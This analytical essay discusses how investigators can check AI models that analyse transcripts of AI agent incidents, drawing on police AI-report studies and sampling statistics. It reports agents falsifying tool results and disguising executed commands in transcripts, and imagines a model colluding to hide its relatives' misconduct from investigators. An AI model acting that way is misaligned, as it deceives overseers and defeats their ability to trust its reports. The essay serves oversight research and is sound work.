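The best-supported remedy is to choose a model from another developer, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that models from the same developer more often make the same errors. The wiki benchmark gives a more specific reason, since OpenAI's models were less likely than others to suggest that an AI company was running the agents itself. But accurate models from different developers also share errors, so investigators should not expect the 4% rate of shared errors that they would see if the models erred independently.

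METR's reader models and the agents they read about all came from OpenAI. OpenAI might well have refused to let the team send unpublished transcripts to a competitor's model. The team could have avoided this by running an open-weight model on OpenAI's premises, much as Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines.

Investigators can also replace the names of companies and models with neutral labels before the second model reads the material. This takes little work, but less evidence supports it. Swapping names in the wiki benchmark made no significant difference, so names may matter less than feared. Neutral labels also don't disguise a familiar writing style. Names can be evidence too, so investigators have to restore them before answering a question that depends on, for example, who owned a server.

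Hiding the first model's conclusions from the second is probably more important. A model that receives only a summary cannot detect an event that the summary left out. If it reads the transcripts after seeing the summary, it may adopt the same interpretation. When two models read the transcripts separately, their agreement is stronger evidence, but the second reading takes as much work as the first.

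Investigators can also give the two models opposed instructions. For the pull request, one model would make the strongest case that the agent was deceiving people, and the other the strongest case for an innocent explanation. The innocent explanation would have to rest on the board's approval, and a person could quickly see how weak that support was. This method helps expose an argument but doesn't measure accuracy, because a model told to find fault will usually find some. METR improved its results only somewhat by changing its prompts, so there is little reason to expect opposed instructions to remove a bias on their own.

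Investigators can use planted cases to measure how well these remedies have worked, which the remedies themselves do not show. People insert transcripts that they know contain the behaviour, without telling the models which ones, and count how many the models find. If a model finds 16 of 20, its recall on such cases is about 80%, with a 95% interval from 56% to 94%.

Planted cases can also show whether two models tend to miss the same ones. Suppose there are 50 planted cases and each model misses ten. If the models share only two misses, the second model catches eight of the ten cases the first one missed. If they share eight, it catches only two, and the investigators would do better to look for a different second model.

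The planted cases have to be as difficult as the real ones. The falsified tool results that METR found would make an easy test. In one, an agent ran a command that should have printed "REAL" and then paused, but the transcript shows "SPOOFTEST" and no pause. Agents later developed a way to run one command while the transcript showed another, which could have produced an ordinary-looking result. A realistic planted case would include a plausible false result and, earlier in the transcript, the traces of preparation that METR says this technique left.

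Investigators who cannot build such cases can use real ones found by other means. METR's team did this informally when it noticed that its sweep for tampering had missed the agent that founded the message board. Investigators have to keep any planted transcripts separate from the evidence so that an invented event does not end up in the findings.

A model might also mislead investigators on purpose. In *Slop-vestigation and the digital pantograph*, Robin Sloan (2026) imagines a "truly sneaky model" that reads its relatives' transcripts and reports that there is nothing to see. Greenblatt expects investigators will have more reason to fear this in future. A second model from another developer would help only if it did not hide the same things. Planted cases would have to be indistinguishable from real ones, because a model that recognised a test could behave well on it. For the findings that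 matter most, investigators need some evidence that has not passed through any model.

### What happens when people check an AI's draft

A human reader is the obvious source of such evidence, but people who start from a model's text may rely on it too much. American police departments have been trying a similar arrangement with Draft One, a product of the body-camera maker Axon. It transcribes the audio from an officer's camera and uses a language model to turn the transcript into a draft report. The officer must correct the draft and vouch for its accuracy.

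Axon's publicity quoted an officer who said that people using Draft One spent 82% less time on reports. According to KQED, a public broadcaster in California, police in Fort Collins, Colorado, found that reports took eight minutes with the tool and 23 without it. But such comparisons can be misleading if officers use the tool mainly for simple incidents.

*No Man's Hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem with a randomised trial in Manchester, New Hampshire. The researchers assigned 42 patrol officers to use Draft One and 43 to write as usual, and timed 755 reports from opening to submission. The tool made no significant difference to how long reports took. An analysis of 6,084 reports over a full year gave the same result.

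The researchers had calculated that the trial could detect a saving of ten minutes per report, compared with a previous average of about 55 minutes. The trial was probably less sensitive than that, because their calculation treated every report as independent even though each officer wrote about nine. It could have missed a modest saving, but it is unlikely to have missed a cut of 82%, or about 45 minutes.

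Checking seems to have used up the time that AI drafting saved. WXYZ's *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports* says that the tool produced reports quickly but officers still had to verify them and correct mistakes. Police in Anchorage, Alaska, gave up the tool after a three-month trial for the same reason, according to the digital rights group EFF. Investigators who check carefully can expect something similar. The comparison is imperfect because an officer could have written the report without AI, whereas METR's team could not have read its transcripts in six days without it.

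The evidence suggests that AI-assisted police reports are less accurate, even when officers spend as long on them as on other reports. The ACLU, a civil liberties organisation, describes a later study in which 92 senior officers rated 80 police reports, 20 of them drafted with Draft One. The raters had spent an average of 22 years approving reports. They could not tell which reports involved AI, but they gave the AI-assisted ones lower marks for accuracy, equivalent to a drop from the 50th to the 36th percentile. Draft One requires officers to review each draft, so some of the problems had presumably survived that review.

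This result is only suggestive. The study measured how accurate the reports seemed to experienced readers and did not count errors against the camera footage. Accuracy was also one of five qualities the readers scored, and its p-value was 0.038. If the tool had no effect on any of the five, and the scores were independent, at least one would have a p-value that low about 18% of the time.

Individual errors can be serious. Fradella and White (2026), in *AI is writing police reports, but studies find it doesn’t save time*, relay an Australian report about a test of Draft One on a past case. The tool wrote that a person with a hidden firearm had previously threatened a woman's life. The officer who reviewed the footage reported that she had said there were "no threats or anything like that". The officer caught the mistake, but was looking for mistakes as part of the test.

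A human reader's attention may fade in routine use. Police1's *AI can write the police report. But who defends it in court?* reports a warning from Eric Atstupenas, a lawyer for the Massachusetts police chiefs' association. He thinks an officer may check every detail of the first few AI drafts, but after dozens of accurate ones may no longer read closely enough to notice an invented fact. The ACLU similarly argues that the models make errors just rarely enough to make people complacent. These arguments come from experience, not measurements, but they suggest that a better model gives its checker less practice at finding errors, so each remaining error may be more likely to go unnoticed.

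Axon tries to keep officers alert by planting errors in the drafts for them to delete. WXYZ watched a demonstration in which the planted error was an alibi "involving a time loop" that cleared the main suspect. An error this obvious shows whether an officer read the page at all, but an officer who catches it might still miss a dropped "no" before "threats".

Checking can also change what the checker believes. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026), 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident, and the experiment continued 24 hours later with an AI-generated report. *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?*, a conference abstract by the same team, states that errors in such reports can distort people's memory and view of an incident.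 Actively reviewing the report gave only partial protection.

An officer can compare the draft with their own memory of the incident. Investigators of an AI incident have no such memory, and reading a model's summary first may shape how they understand every transcript they open afterwards. For the most important transcripts, they could write their own account before looking at the model's.

### Tracing claims to their sources

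Source tracing is the most dependable form of human checking because the investigator goes back to the evidence. They have to read the cited passage and enough of the surrounding transcript to understand what was happening.

A program that only checks whether the quoted words exist would not have caught the error in the Australian draft, because the woman did use the word "threats". In the pull request case, a search for the board's approval would also have found it, but a person who traced the approval would have seen that it came from other attackers.

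If tracing a claim takes ten minutes, tracing every claim in a report with 200 of them takes about 33 hours. At five claims a page, tracing every claim in the thousand or so pages that METR's analysis agents wrote would take more than 800 hours, or about 20 weeks of full-time work.

The investigators therefore had to choose which claims to check by hand. In a passage that Sloan quotes, Greenblatt writes that they did their best to check the most important ones, and tried to make the analysis agents set out their arguments and evidence clearly enough for a person to judge. METR also attributes some claims in its report to an analysis agent instead of stating them as fact, including an explanation of why agents did not alert humans. This takes almost no effort and lets readers see which claims depend on a model's analysis.

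Some claims can't be traced to a specific passage. If a model reports that no agent tried to alert anyone, the only evidence it can cite is the whole dataset, so the investigator needs an estimate of the model's recall instead. To check a count, the investigator has to trace a sample of the items counted. Tracing also can't uncover anything the model left out, because it starts from what the report contains.

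In other cases the people running the analysis choose not to see the source. Sloan describes an Anthropic tool in which Claude models sort and summarise users' conversations. Researchers read only the summaries, which protects users' privacy. This is sensible for studying how people use a product, but in an incident investigation it would make source tracing impossible.

### How much a spot check can catch

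Since investigators can rarely trace everything, they often check a random selection of claims. Suppose a report contains 200 claims and ten are false. An investigator who checks 20 at random will find one false claim on average, but will find none about 34% of the time:

chance of finding none = (180/200) × (179/199) × … × (171/191) = about 0.34

The ten fractions give the chance that each false claim in turn falls outside the sample. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one, the investigator would need to check 51 claims, a quarter of the report. Catching one would show that the report needs a fuller check, because up to nine other false claims could remain.

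If all 20 checked claims are correct, the report's 200 claims could still plausibly include as many as 26 false ones (13%). If ten of the 200 are false, a checker who recognises only half of the false claims they read will find no errors in a sample of 20 about 60% of the time.

Investigators can do better by concentrating on the claims most likely to be wrong. Suppose 40 of the 200 claims concern motives, and all ten false ones are among them. Checking a random 20 of those 40 would have less than a one in 1,000 chance of missing all ten. In the Hugging Face investigation, Sol had particular trouble with motives, code words and deception, which suggests focusing on claims about those. A smaller random sample of the remaining claims would help catch unexpected kinds of error.

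It would also be reasonable to trace every claim that a main conclusion depends on. If 15 of the 200 claims support the finding that agents deceived people, tracing all 15 takes two and a half hours. A random sample of 20 claims would include only one or two of them.

### What people notice only by reading

None of these checks replaces reading as a source of new questions. Sloan points out that someone who has a model read documents gets answers to the questions they asked, while someone who reads the documents also comes away with new ones. Each of METR's twelve sweeps looked for a behaviour the team had already thought of, and the one for transcript tampering came only after follow-up work had found falsified results.

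METR also tried telling the analysis agent to report anything interesting. This only partly solves the problem, because the agent then decides what counts as interesting, and that is the judgement investigators most need to make themselves.

People can read only a small part of the evidence from a large incident, and if they spend all of their time checking the model's most important claims, they will see only passages that the model selected. Three investigators who each read for two hours a day at 250 words a minute would read 90,000 words a day in total. If they spent a third of that time on passages chosen at random, they would read about 30,000 words a day that no model had picked for them. Doing this early in the investigation would leave time to run a new sweep on anything that puzzled them.
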